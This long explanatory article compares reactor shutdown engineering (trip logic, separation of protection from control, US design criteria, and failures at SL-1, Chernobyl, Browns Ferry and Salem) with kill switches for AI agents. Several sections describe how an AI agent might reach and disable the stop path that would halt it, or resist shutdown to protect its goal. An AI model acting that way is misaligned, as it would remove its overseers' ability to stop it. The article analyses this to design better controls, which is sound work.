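# Reactor control rods and AI kill switches: can a shutdown system be kept out of an AI agent's reach?

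## What are control rods and AI kill switches, and why compare them?

A control rod is a rod of neutron-absorbing material that slows or stops a nuclear chain reaction when it enters a reactor's core. An AI kill switch is any mechanism meant to halt an AI system, on command or automatically. Reactor engineers have worked for decades to keep the equipment that orders a shutdown separate from the equipment that runs the plant. AI kill switches are newer, and specialists disagree about what the term covers.

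The comparison matters in practice because of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue tasks by taking actions through software tools. Some agents can log into accounts, run programs and rent computers, so they may be able to alter the mechanism that would stop them. A reactor's rod release is separate from the system that runs the reactor. Whether an agent's off switch can be equally separate from the agent depends on the physics of reactor shutdown and on what an agent consists of.

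### The chain reaction and the rods

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and a few new neutrons, 2.43 on average according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text, the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. If at least one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. The rest leak out of the core or are absorbed by water, steel and other material that does not split. Engineers describe this balance with the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. The reactor is critical when k = 1, and its power holds steady. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

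The NRC manual gives a typical neutron balance that starts with 1,000 fast neutrons. Extra fissions raise the count to 1,175, and losses then reduce it to 981 slow neutrons. The fuel absorbs 488 of these, and other materials in the core absorb the remaining 493. Each neutron absorbed in the fuel yields 2.05 new ones on average, so the next generation starts with 1,000 again. A control rod absorbs neutrons that the fuel would otherwise have absorbed. If it captures just one, the next generation starts with about 998, and k drops to 0.998.

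Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, is the usual measure of how far a reactor is from criticality. It is zero when the reactor is critical, positive when power is growing and negative when power is falling. Pulling a rod out adds reactivity, and pushing it in removes some.

Rods typically contain silver, indium, cadmium, boron or hafnium, according to *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy (DOE) textbook. Operators use them for coarse adjustment, fine adjustment and very fast shutdown, called a scram or reactor trip. The DOE says one set of rods can do all of these jobs, so a reactor's shutdown system doesn't need its own rods. It can instead have separate equipment for releasing the shared rods.

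Designers also make the rods enter the core quickly but withdraw slowly. *Nuclear Physics & Reactor Theory* (Groh, 2004), a training text on Canada's CANDU reactors, describes rod drives with motors too small to withdraw a rod quickly. If the software and the interlocks both fail, the motor still limits how fast reactivity can rise.

### Delayed neutrons

Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt: they appear within about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds of the split, and each lives for roughly 0.0001 seconds before something absorbs it. Suppose an operator raises k from 1 to 1.001. If every neutron were prompt, a second would hold 10,000 generations, and in that second power would grow by a factor of

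1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000.

No motor or operator could keep up with that. Control is possible because about 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed. The radioactive decay of fission products releases them, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. With k at 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone give a multiplication of 0.9935 × 1.001, or about 0.994. Because this is less than 1, the reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, and their delay limits how fast it grows.

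The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019), and Groh both set out the standard approximation:

P(t) = P₀ × β/(β − ρ) × e^(t/τ), where τ ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ).

Here P₀ is the starting power, β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed (0.0065), and λ is the decay constant of the nuclei that emit the delayed neutrons (about 0.08 per second). The reactor period τ is the time in which power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. For k = 1.001, the middle factor is 1.18 and the period is about 69 seconds. Power jumps by about 18% within a few tenths of a second, as the prompt neutrons settle at a new level, then climbs by about 1.5% a second, doubling about every 48 seconds. In a power reactor, the warming fuel would usually slow the climb further.

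This margin disappears as ρ approaches β. At a k of about 1.007, the reactor is critical on prompt neutrons alone, and delayed neutrons no longer slow the rise in power. Groh warns that operators lose effective control well before that point and puts the trip at a period of 10 seconds. With the constants above, that period corresponds to a reactivity of 0.0036, a little over halfway to the threshold. The threshold also falls as plutonium builds up. In the IAEA's example, β drops from 0.0070 with fresh fuel to 0.0054 at the end of the core's life.

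The same formula describes a scram, with ρ negative. Rods that insert a reactivity of −0.05 cut the fission power to about 12% almost at once. After that, extra absorber hardly speeds the decline, because the longest-lived neutron-emitting fission products limit it to a factor of e every 80 seconds. Radioactive decay also keeps heating the fuel. Groh puts this decay heat at 6% to 7% of full power right after shutdown and below 1% after eight hours, so the pumps have to keep running after the rods are inserted.

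### The parts of a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is built around its model weights, the numbers produced by training, often many billions of them. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until an inference server, a computer with specialised chips, loads them and uses them to calculate outputs from inputs. A server may work for many customers at once, and there may be copies of the same weights on many servers.

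The harness is the program that feeds the model inputs, runs its tool calls and keeps it going. In each round, it sends the model the task, the record so far and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and begins the next round. Without a harness, the model would answer once and stop. This loop is the closest thing in an agent to a chain reaction, because each output sets off the next input.

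Tools are functions that the harness can run on the model's behalf, such as reading a file, searching the web, executing a command or placing an order. How much a tool can do depends on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account or service. A tool for running commands is fairly harmless with credentials for an empty test machine, but much more dangerous with credentials for a company's whole cloud account.

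Large computing systems also have a control plane, the administrative layer used to create, change and delete machines, accounts and permissions. An agent that maintains infrastructure needs some access to it to make these changes. An agent may also start sub-agents to take on pieces of its task. Each sub-agent has its own loop and sometimes its own machine and credentials.

These parts often have different owners. An AI developer may hold the weights and the inference servers, while a software firm runs the harness, a customer issues the credentials, and a cloud provider operates the control plane. Each can stop part of the system, but it is less clear that any one of them can stop all of it.

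### Kill switch, stop path and reach

In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall asked several experts and got different answers. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND first suggested cutting the servers' power or network connection, which he thinks is "probably technically trivial" locally but almost impossible on a global scale. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested chips that run only as long as a message from the authorities arrives every minute. That would be a fail-safe design, meaning that loss of power, signal or parts leads to shutdown. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute finds the image of a single switch reductive.

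Part of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the switch. A button is only the visible end of a stop path, which is everything a shutdown needs to work: the sensor, the decision, the command channel, the actuator, the power supply and the people. For an agent in a cloud account, the stop path might run from a monitoring program to the employee who reads its alerts, then to the account with the right to issue a stop, the network that carries the order and the program that ends the agent's processes. If one of these fails and has no substitute, pressing the button won't stop the agent.

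An agent's reach is everything it can change, directly or through a chain of permissions, other programs or people. For example, an agent may lack permission to turn off a monitor but have permission to reconfigure the machine the monitor runs on, which puts the monitor within its reach. For the comparison with a reactor, an off switch is separate from an agent when no part of the stop path is within the agent's reach.

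### Who has compared AI with nuclear safety

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. They fall into four groups: the early history of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the regulatory group draws on power plants, and it deals more with risk management, oversight, liability and incident reporting than with the engineering of a shutdown. The reviewed works repeatedly cite the same differences: AI is intangible software, it advances faster, private companies lead it, inspectors would struggle to verify its use, and there is no global consensus on its risks. Hatz thinks the analogy can still be useful, because learning why a nuclear measure would fail for AI is itself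 a finding.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) look more closely at reactor engineering in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They discuss defence in depth, the practice of stacking several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. In nuclear power the layers should be independent of each other, diverse in design and redundant. Ee and colleagues think these principles are useful for AI but that many of the specific measures transfer badly. Reactors are hardware, so engineers can estimate how often a part will fail and install a spare. Software failures tend to be systematic, so a second copy of a faulty program will usually fail on the same input. Reactors also come in a small number of well-understood designs and have accidents that follow a few known courses, whereas AI systems vary widely in design and in how they go wrong. And operators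 can shut a reactor down to reach a safe state, in which it does no further harm if left alone. (Because of decay heat, this holds only while the cooling works.) Their preferred model is cybersecurity, which deals with changing systems and determined adversaries.

Some of these differences between the two technologies matter more than others for an off switch. The line between hardware and software is blurred, since nuclear plants increasingly use digital instruments and every inference server relies on a physical power connection. The variety of failures complicates the decision to shut down more than the shutdown itself, because a scram works the same way whatever made the power rise.

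Safe states are a harder problem for the comparison. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares agents with refineries and other process plants, where cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Automatic systems there take the plant to a defined safe state. An agent halted halfway leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that the simple case for an off switch assumes that people can spot the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it creates no greater hazard. A reactor core, which sits in one vessel with detectors around it, meets these conditions fairly well, but an agent working across several companies' systems may meet none of them.

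### A reactor does not plan

The central difference is that an AI agent might respond to the prospect of being shut down, while neutrons respond only to physical conditions such as absorbers and temperature. Rods can fail to drop because of wear, bad design, human error or sabotage, but never because the core has acted to stop them. Engineers can therefore calculate how much a backup system helps. If two independent shutdown systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together about once in a million.

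An agent that plans may act in advance to change the chance that a stop path works. If it disables one stop path, it has the same reason to disable the next. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause, here the agent, disables several safeguards that were assumed to be independent. The one-in-a-million figure would then no longer apply.

An agent can resist shutdown without wanting to live. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), behaviour that protects a goal can emerge from a goal, some information, the means, room to operate and sufficient intelligence, and the agent need not be superintelligent. The same paper holds that developers can control much of this, including the goals they set and the actions they allow. An agent's goals are hard to inspect from outside, but its means are easier to check because an engineer can trace its permissions without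 knowing its goals. If an agent can't reach any part of the stop path, it can no more prevent a shutdown than a reactor core can, even if it is bent on finishing its task.

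## How is a reactor's shutdown system separated from the reactor it stops?

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, the control system runs the plant in normal operation and raises and lowers the control rods. A separate protection system monitors the reactor for dangerous conditions. If it detects them, it shuts the reactor down by cutting off the electricity that holds the rods up, which makes them drop. The control system cannot restore that electricity.

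### A trip in a pressurised water reactor

In its manual on Westinghouse plants, the NRC describes a trip that occurs when a fault raises the pressure in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water, past the limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar). Four sensors measure this pressure, each in its own channel with its own cable route and power supply. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable keeps its output on while the reading is below the limit and turns it off when the reading reaches the limit. This cuts the current to a relay in each of two logic cabinets, train A and train B, and each relay opens a contact.

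At least two of the four channels must trip to stop the reactor. The logic in each train then cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed, and the breaker opens. The two breakers are in series on the line that powers the rod drives, so either one can cut the power to every drive. The drives grip the rods with electromagnetic latches, which release when they lose current, and the rods fall into the core. Free fall through a typical core, about 3.7 metres tall, would take 0.9 seconds, but water slows the rods, so they take two seconds or a little more.

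Each breaker also has a second coil, called the shunt coil. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* says that this coil normally carries no current, and that a trip signal energises it to force the breaker open. Either coil can open the breaker on its own, so the first still works when power is lost, and the shunt coil is a backup if the first coil's mechanism sticks.

High pressure is one of 16 representative trip signals in the same description. Others include too many neutrons, a neutron count that changes too fast, low coolant flow and the shutdown of the turbine. Some signals allow the reactor to trip before a problem develops. For example, when the turbine stops taking steam, the reactor can trip before the heat builds up. An accident will usually disturb several of these measurements, so the plant doesn't depend on a single kind of sensor to detect it.

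The two-out-of-four rule is a compromise between missing a real danger and stopping the plant for nothing. Suppose each channel has a probability p of missing a real danger and a probability q of signalling a false one, and that the channels fail independently. The system misses a danger only if at least three channels miss it, and trips falsely only if at least two signal falsely:

P(miss) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

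P(false trip) = 6q²(1 − q)² + 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

With p and q both set at an illustrative 1 in 100, common voting rules compare as follows.

| Channels needed for a trip | Missed dangers per million | False trips per million |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 19,900 |
| Both of two | 19,900 | 100 |
| Two of three | 298 | 298 |
| One from each of two pairs | 200 | 396 |
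| Two of four | 4 | 592 |

A common-cause failure of three channels would cancel these gains. The automatic trip also depends on the parts after the vote. The NRC once warned plants about repeated problems with the circuit boards that carry the trip order to the breakers, because losing both boards would disable the automatic trip.

Protection systems are reliable enough that their failure adds little to estimates of accident risk. In the NRC manual, it contributes 6.3% of the core-damage risk at the Surry plant and 1.3% at Sequoyah. But if analysts assume the protection system has already failed, the estimated risk rises by a factor of 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah.

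### One set of rods, two systems

In a pressurised water reactor, a scram drops both the rods reserved for shutdown and the rods that the control system moves. The shutdown rods stay withdrawn during normal operation. The control system moves the others automatically to hold the coolant at the temperature the NRC manual describes as the programmed average. Both kinds hang from drives that draw power through the same two breakers.

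The separation therefore lies in the power supply. The control system can withdraw a rod, or even hold it still, only with current that has passed through the breakers. Once they open, a faulty controller may keep sending withdrawal commands, but the drives have no power to carry them out. The protection system doesn't need to find the fault, correct the command or send a competing one.

Information is harder to separate than power, because both systems need pressure, temperature and neutron-level readings, and the control system sometimes takes them from the protection system's sensors. The NRC manual describes an isolation amplifier where the signal leaves the protection channel. It prevents a short circuit, broken wire or stray voltage on the control side from affecting the protection side, and no signal that has passed through it returns to the protection equipment. Newer solid-state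 versions send status information to the control board and the plant computer as light, so no electrical connection joins the two sides.

Sharing a sensor still creates a hazard that isolation can't remove. Suppose a shared pressure sensor fails and reads low. The control system responds by raising the pressure, and the protection channel that uses the same sensor can't detect the rise. One failure has both caused the danger and disabled one of the four protection channels. The design must survive this plus one more independent failure. With four sensors, two good ones remain, which is enough for a two-out-of-four vote to trip the reactor. With three, only one would remain, too few for a two-out-of-three vote.

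Testing the breakers creates another way to bypass the protection system. Technicians have to test them while the reactor runs, but opening one would drop the rods, so they close a bypass breaker alongside it to keep the power flowing. If one bypass breaker is closed and someone tries to close the other, an interlock opens both, which prevents anyone from bypassing both trains at once. An alarm in the control room shows that a bypass is in place, and the plant must treat the bypassed train as out of service. Sensor channels are simpler to test. A technician sets one to its tripped position, and any one of the other three can then complete the vote to shut down the reactor.

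The solid-state design reduces the need for bypasses. Its test circuit checks the logic with pulses too short for the breaker's coil to respond to, so technicians can test every combination of trip signals without opening the breaker. Testing one train's logic this way takes about an hour, compared with four hours for the older relay design.

### When gravity points the wrong way

In a boiling water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel, and the equipment for separating and drying the steam sits above the core. The control rods therefore enter from below. Because gravity would pull them out, the designers use stored pressure to push them in.

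Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description* uses Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania as its example. Each of the reactor's 185 control rods has its own hydraulic unit with a tank of pressurised water called an accumulator. Two electrically operated pilot valves keep air pressure on the larger valves that hold the water back. When both pilot valves lose current, the air escapes, the larger valves open and the water drives the rod up into the core. If only one of the larger valves, the outlet valve, opens, the pressure in the reactor vessel can drive the rod in, though more slowly.

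The sensor channels form two pairs, and a full scram needs a signal from at least one channel in each. Two signals from the same pair produce only a half trip, which moves no rods. In the table above, this rule misses more dangers than a two-out-of-four vote but causes fewer false trips.

Some parts of this design are not fail-safe. Two backup valves can release the air from all the hydraulic units at once, but they need electricity to open. A power cut would therefore disable them, though it would also set off the main scram. All 185 rod drives also share a drain, the scram discharge volume, which receives the water each rod pushes out of its drive as it rises. If that space were already full, no rod could enter the core, so level switches trip the reactor before too much water collects there.

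Boiling water reactors can also stop the reaction without rods, by pumping a boron solution into the vessel. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* describes this as a backup independent of the control rod system. The backup must be able to shut the reactor down from full power with every rod withdrawn, and keep it shut down as the water cools to 70°F (21°C), even though cooling adds reactivity.

The backup takes up to ten minutes to inject enough boron, while a scram takes seconds, according to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011). In the system the manual describes, an operator turns a key, which starts one of two pumps and fires small explosive charges that open two valves, either of which can carry the full flow. The charges need electricity to fire, so a power cut can't set them off. A current of about 3 milliamperes, far below the 2 amperes needed to fire them, runs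 through the firing circuits all the time. If a wire breaks, a light goes out and an alarm sounds.

### Two complete shutdown systems

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, go further by having two fast shutdown systems. Shutdown System 1 drops cadmium rods into the core from above. Electromagnetic clutches hold the rods up until a trip cuts the current to the clutches. The rods then fall by gravity, and springs speed up the start of the fall. Shutdown System 2 uses high-pressure helium to inject gadolinium nitrate, another neutron absorber, through horizontal nozzles into the moderator, the heavy water that slows neutrons. The moderator sits in a low-pressure tank, separate from the hot coolant.

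Each of a CANDU's two shutdown systems has its own sensors and three logic channels, any two of which can trip the reactor. Designers also keep the two systems' equipment apart, with the rods entering from the top and the nozzles from the side, so damage in one place is less likely to disable both. Either system can shut down the reactor alone. Neither shares its absorbers with the control system, which adjusts power with compartments of ordinary water and separate rods. A CANDU therefore does have dedicated emergency rods, as people commonly imagine.

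The Clinch River breeder reactor, a US project that the government cancelled in 1983, had an intermediate arrangement. *Reactor control and shutdown systems* describes two sets of rods with different drives. One set controlled the plant, while the other stayed fully withdrawn. In a trip, both fell under gravity, one helped by a spring and the other by hydraulic pressure. A fault in one kind of drive would leave the other working, but both sets still needed clear channels to slide into the core.

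### What US rules require

These designs reflect rules as well as engineering judgement. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, became Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations in 1971. CustomsMobile, a website that reposts US regulations, carries the appendix's text as of August 2026. Five of the criteria bear most directly on separation.

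Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable the protection function and that operators be able to test the system while the reactor runs. Taking one channel out of service must not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the designer can show that the system is still reliable enough.

Criterion 22 requires the redundant channels to be independent, so that earthquakes, maintenance, testing and accident conditions do not disable them at the same time. Designers must use different measurements, components or principles of operation, known as diversity, "to the extent practical".

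If the protection system loses power, is disconnected or is exposed to conditions such as fire or steam, Criterion 23 requires it to fail into a safe state or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. The second option is needed because some safety equipment has to run. Cutting power drops the rods, but it also stops the electric pumps that remove decay heat.

Criterion 24 requires a reactor's protection system to be separated from its control systems. If a part of the control system fails, or a part that both systems share, what remains must still meet all the requirements for a protection system. The two may be connected only in ways that don't significantly impair safety. Plants can therefore share sensors between them, provided they have isolation amplifiers and enough spare channels.

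Criterion 26 requires two independent ways to control reactivity, with different design principles. One must use rods, and the other must handle planned changes in power. One of the two must also be able to keep the reactor shut down when cold. The criterion does not require a second fast shutdown system. Pressurised water reactors use boron dissolved in the coolant as their second system, and it changes power much more slowly than a scram. The US standard therefore requires less diversity than the CANDU design provides.

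Criterion 26 also calls for a margin for stuck rods. In the usual calculation, engineers assume that the most effective rod stays out of the core while the others fall. Take a reactor whose rods are worth 0.070 in reactivity altogether, with 0.012 from the strongest. The engineer counts only 0.058. As the fuel and water cool after shutdown, they may give back 0.030. The reactor then ends safely below criticality, at a reactivity of −0.028 (k of about 0.973). (These are round figures for illustration.)

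The regulations also incorporate standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), including the 1991 and 2018 editions of IEEE 603, which covers nuclear safety systems. Which standard applies depends partly on when the plant was licensed. IEEE 603 requires independence between redundant parts of a safety system, and between the safety system and everything else in the plant. This includes protection against both faults in other systems and what those systems may do as a result. Once a protective action starts, it must run to completion, and returning the system to normal then requires a deliberate act by an operator. This prevents a shutdown triggered by a brief danger signal from canceling itself when the signal disappears.

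The criteria leave one gap that matters for AI. They set a demanding standard by counting several failures with a single cause as one failure. But their introduction lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" as a matter that still needs suitable design requirements. An AI agent that deliberately disabled several safeguards would closely fit that description.

The wording may also change. In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said one of the proposed rules "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" when he announced it. Even if the wording changes, there is still an engineering reason for separation, because without it a fault in the control system could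 both cause an accident and prevent the shutdown.

### Ten properties of a separate shutdown system

The designs and rules above yield ten properties that can also be checked in a shutdown system for an AI agent.

1. The protection system measures danger for itself and does not rely on the control system's account of what is happening.
2. Signals may pass from protection to control, but the control system can't send anything back that changes the protection system.
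3. A shutdown removes something the control system needs in order to act and can't supply for itself.
4. Loss of power, signal or parts leads to shutdown.
5. The final step uses energy that is already in place, such as gravity or stored pressure.
6. The shutdown works despite any single failure, including the loss of its most effective part.
7. A second way to stop the process works on a different principle and shares as little as possible with the first.
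8. Operators can test the system during normal operation, and any bypass is limited, visible and temporary.
9. Once a shutdown starts, it finishes, and only a deliberate human act can restart the process.
10. The control system can't create danger faster than the protection system can respond.

The tenth property comes from Criteria 25 and 28. Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. Criterion 28 limits how much reactivity the controls can add, and how fast. Without those limits, the controls could destroy the core before the protection system had time to drop the rods.

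Real reactors don't have all ten properties in every part. Shared sensors weaken the first, and the boron system's explosive valves lack the fourth. Engineers make up for such weaknesses with spare channels and continuous checks, and regulators can ask for the analysis behind each exception.

### A learned controller at the rods

The analogy becomes literal in a reactor controlled by AI, where a learned model would run the control system and a conventional protection system could still overrule it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC anticipates autonomous operation in its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors. It also cites a 2024 assessment in which the NRC expects models based on physics, rather than learned models alone, in roles that matter for safety.

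GURU is a system of AI agents from the US company MSBAI. Its learned models propose actions, and a separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits before it can reach a tool or an actuator. A validated physics model then makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one nears the edge of its safe range. They have applied their method to detecting anomalies in reactors. For reactor control, they outline a digital twin, a detailed simulation that runs alongside a microreactor, but several of the mechanisms it would need are still research targets. Their strongest test results come from aerodynamics and space operations, so the evidence supports the general design more than its use at a reactor.

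A rules engine that checks commands must sit on every route from the AI model to the equipment, and its rules must identify dangerous commands. The protection system in a pressurised water reactor can cut the power without checking commands. If the rods withdraw too far, the neutron count rises and the breakers open, whether a person, a worn relay or a learned model caused the withdrawal. A plant could use both, with the rules engine preventing many bad actions and the trip breakers covering those it missed.

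In principle, a learned model could replace the ordinary temperature controller without any change to the breakers, sensors or trip logic. It could read plant data through the existing isolation devices and send commands only to the rod drives and other normal controls. It would have no more power to stop a trip than the controller it replaced. That would change if engineers also gave the model access to the maintenance computer, the trip limits or the test panel, because they would be connecting it to the protection system by another route, even if the isolation amplifiers still worked.

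The safety analysis would also need to change. Criterion 25 addresses single malfunctions, but a learned controller might combine several permitted actions in a way that no broken part would, such as withdrawing rods while changing the coolant temperature. Engineers would have to search for the worst combination the controller could command and show that the protection system could handle it. Fixed limits on rod speed and total reactivity make that search easier.

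Even a perfect automatic trip would not stop a learned controller that ran the plant inefficiently or wore out its equipment while keeping every measurement within limits. Operators would have to notice the problem themselves and use the manual trip, which in a Westinghouse plant sends a shutdown order to both trains.

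## How have independent shutdown systems failed, by accident and by attack?

Four reactors had serious shutdown failures between 1961 and 1986, and none of them involved an attacker. At SL-1 and Chernobyl, moving the control rods added to the danger. At Browns Ferry and Salem, parts that engineers had counted as separate safeguards failed together. Reliability engineers can estimate the probability of such joint failures, but they assume that nobody is trying to cause them. That assumption no longer holds for industrial safety equipment, which attackers have since reached.

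### When moving a rod caused the danger

SL-1 was a small prototype reactor in Idaho that the US Army hoped would lead to power plants for Arctic radar stations. On the evening of 3 January 1961, while it was shut down for maintenance, a crew of three was reconnecting its control rods to their drives. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024), the job included lifting a rod about 3 inches (8 cm) by hand. Investigators found that the central rod had come up 26¼ inches (67 cm), almost the full height of the fuel.

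The SL-1 reactor became critical on prompt neutrons alone. Within four milliseconds it released enough heat to turn the water around the fuel into steam. The steam ended the chain reaction but threw the water above the fuel against the vessel's lid. The vessel jumped nine feet (2.7 metres), and all three men died. It was the first fatal reactor accident in the United States (Tardiff, 1962, *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*).

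The investigators built a mock-up and found that most men could lift the rod with little difficulty. They concluded that lifting it by hand was the only way of withdrawing it that fitted the evidence. This doesn't explain why someone lifted it so far, but Idaho National Laboratory notes that the rod had a history of sticking, and it may have come free suddenly. Crew members knew the danger, and told investigators they had often talked about yanking the rod out if the Russians ever reached their radar station.

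At SL-1, the controls could create danger faster than the protection system could respond. A two-second scram takes 500 times as long as the burst that destroyed the reactor. A motor would have limited the rod's speed, but the day shift had disconnected the rods from their drives. The reactor could also become critical with only its strongest rod withdrawn. What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* lists two design lessons: drives should limit how fast a rod can come out, and a shut-down reactor should not become critical when only one rod is withdrawn.

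At Chernobyl Unit 4 in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the shutdown itself added reactivity. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to cool the fuel. The water absorbs neutrons that the graphite would let through, so removing water can speed up the reaction. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below its absorber. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber got there.

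The size of this "positive scram" effect depended on the state of the reactor, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Conditions that night were close to the worst possible. Too few rods were partly inserted, and the upper and lower halves of the seven-metre core were running almost as two separate reactors, so extra reactivity at the bottom could set off the lower half by itself. Boiling added more reactivity. With fuel that had been in use for some time, losing all the cooling water would have added four to five times β, the fraction of delayed neutrons, and one β is enough for prompt criticality. The rods needed 18 seconds to enter the core fully, compared with about two in a pressurised water reactor.

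The IAEA's advisory group thinks the scram "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". It isn't certain, because a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have started much the same accident. Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

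Operators at Chernobyl could also bypass automatic trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed it. This broke the rule that bypasses should be limited, visible and temporary. According to an early account of the accident, one trip, linked to the turbines, would have saved the reactor if it had not been blocked. The IAEA group withdrew that judgement after learning of the positive scram, because an earlier trip would have sent the same rods into the core.

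All ten properties of a separate shutdown system are based on the assumption that the shutdown action reduces the danger immediately. At Chernobyl, inserting the control rods increased the danger at first. A test showing that the rods moved on command would not have revealed this fault, because the effect depended on the rods' starting positions and the state of the core.

### Backups with a shared weakness

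On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, scrammed the reactor from about a third of full power as a routine step before maintenance. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of the 185 control rods failed to insert fully, all on the east side. A second scram left 59 partly withdrawn, and a third left 47. The fourth inserted them all, about 15 minutes after the first.

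The problem was in the scram discharge volume, the drain that all the drives shared. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, estimated that only about 40 gallons (150 litres) of the eastern half's roughly 300-gallon capacity was free at the first scram. Water already filled the rest, probably because something had blocked a drain or a vent, though investigators never found the obstruction.

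Level switches should have tripped the reactor before the water became a problem. They sat in a tank on the west side, and the eastern half drained into it through about 150 feet (46 metres) of narrow pipe that dropped only 19 inches (48 cm). The tank could empty faster than this pipe filled it, so the switches could miss a rising level in the east. The tank emptied into a waste-drain system that engineers had not classed as safety equipment. One blocked pipe could therefore disable both the switches and many rods, which violated the requirement that a shutdown work despite any single failure.

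The investigation also found a gap in the fail-safe design. A complete loss of air pressure opens the scram valves and drives the rods in, but a partial loss might open them only slightly, letting water leak into the drain without moving any rods. Lanik calculated that this leak could reach 370 gallons (1,400 litres) a minute, enough to fill the discharge volume in under two minutes. The reactor would then be running without a working scram. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to install equipment that starts a scram automatically when the air pressure falls too low.

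On 22 February 1983, Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse plant in New Jersey, was at 20% power when low water in the steam generators triggered an automatic trip. Neither of the two trip breakers opened to cut the power holding up the control rods. Operators who had seen the water level falling tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the investigation that followed looked at why the operators had tripped the reactor, and it missed the breaker failure. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and operators tripped the reactor by hand after 25 seconds. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, these were the first times a US commercial reactor failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

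The same latch mechanism had jammed in both breakers. It was part of the coil that opens a breaker when the coil loses current, and at the time the automatic signal acted only on that coil. The manual trip also sent current to the shunt coil, which forced the breakers open. Because of Salem, Westinghouse plants now use the shunt coil in automatic trips too.

The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to wear from improper maintenance and notes that the agency had alerted plants to closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. A breaker at Salem's other reactor had failed on 6 January 1983. The NRC later found that staff then serviced the Unit 1 breakers under work orders that classed the job as not safety related. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, they also applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the latches stick. A second breaker protected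 the plant against a random fault in the first, but much less against poor maintenance, because the same people maintained both breakers in the same way.

### The rule that followed

The failures at Browns Ferry and Salem settled a long argument about whether scram systems were reliable enough. In June 1984 the NRC published 10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. An anticipated transient is a disturbance expected during a plant's life, such as the loss of a pump.

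Every pressurised water reactor must have separate equipment that stops the turbine and starts the emergency feedwater pumps if the reactor fails to trip. Plants built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, independent scram system of a different kind. Boiling water reactors need another way to release the air that holds the scram valves closed, an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a boron system with a set minimum capacity. The old and new systems release the same rods and may share sensors, because they must be independent only from the sensor's output onward.

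After the failure at Salem, NRC staff proposed a second scram system for Westinghouse plants like it. The plants did not have to add one, partly because their larger relief valves help them survive a failed trip. At an NRC meeting on the proposal, W. Kerr asked how a second system would fix a problem that the staff themselves had blamed on poor maintenance and management. His objection has some force, because a crew that neglects one system may neglect two. But a system that works differently needs different maintenance, and a bad lubricant is less likely to jam both.

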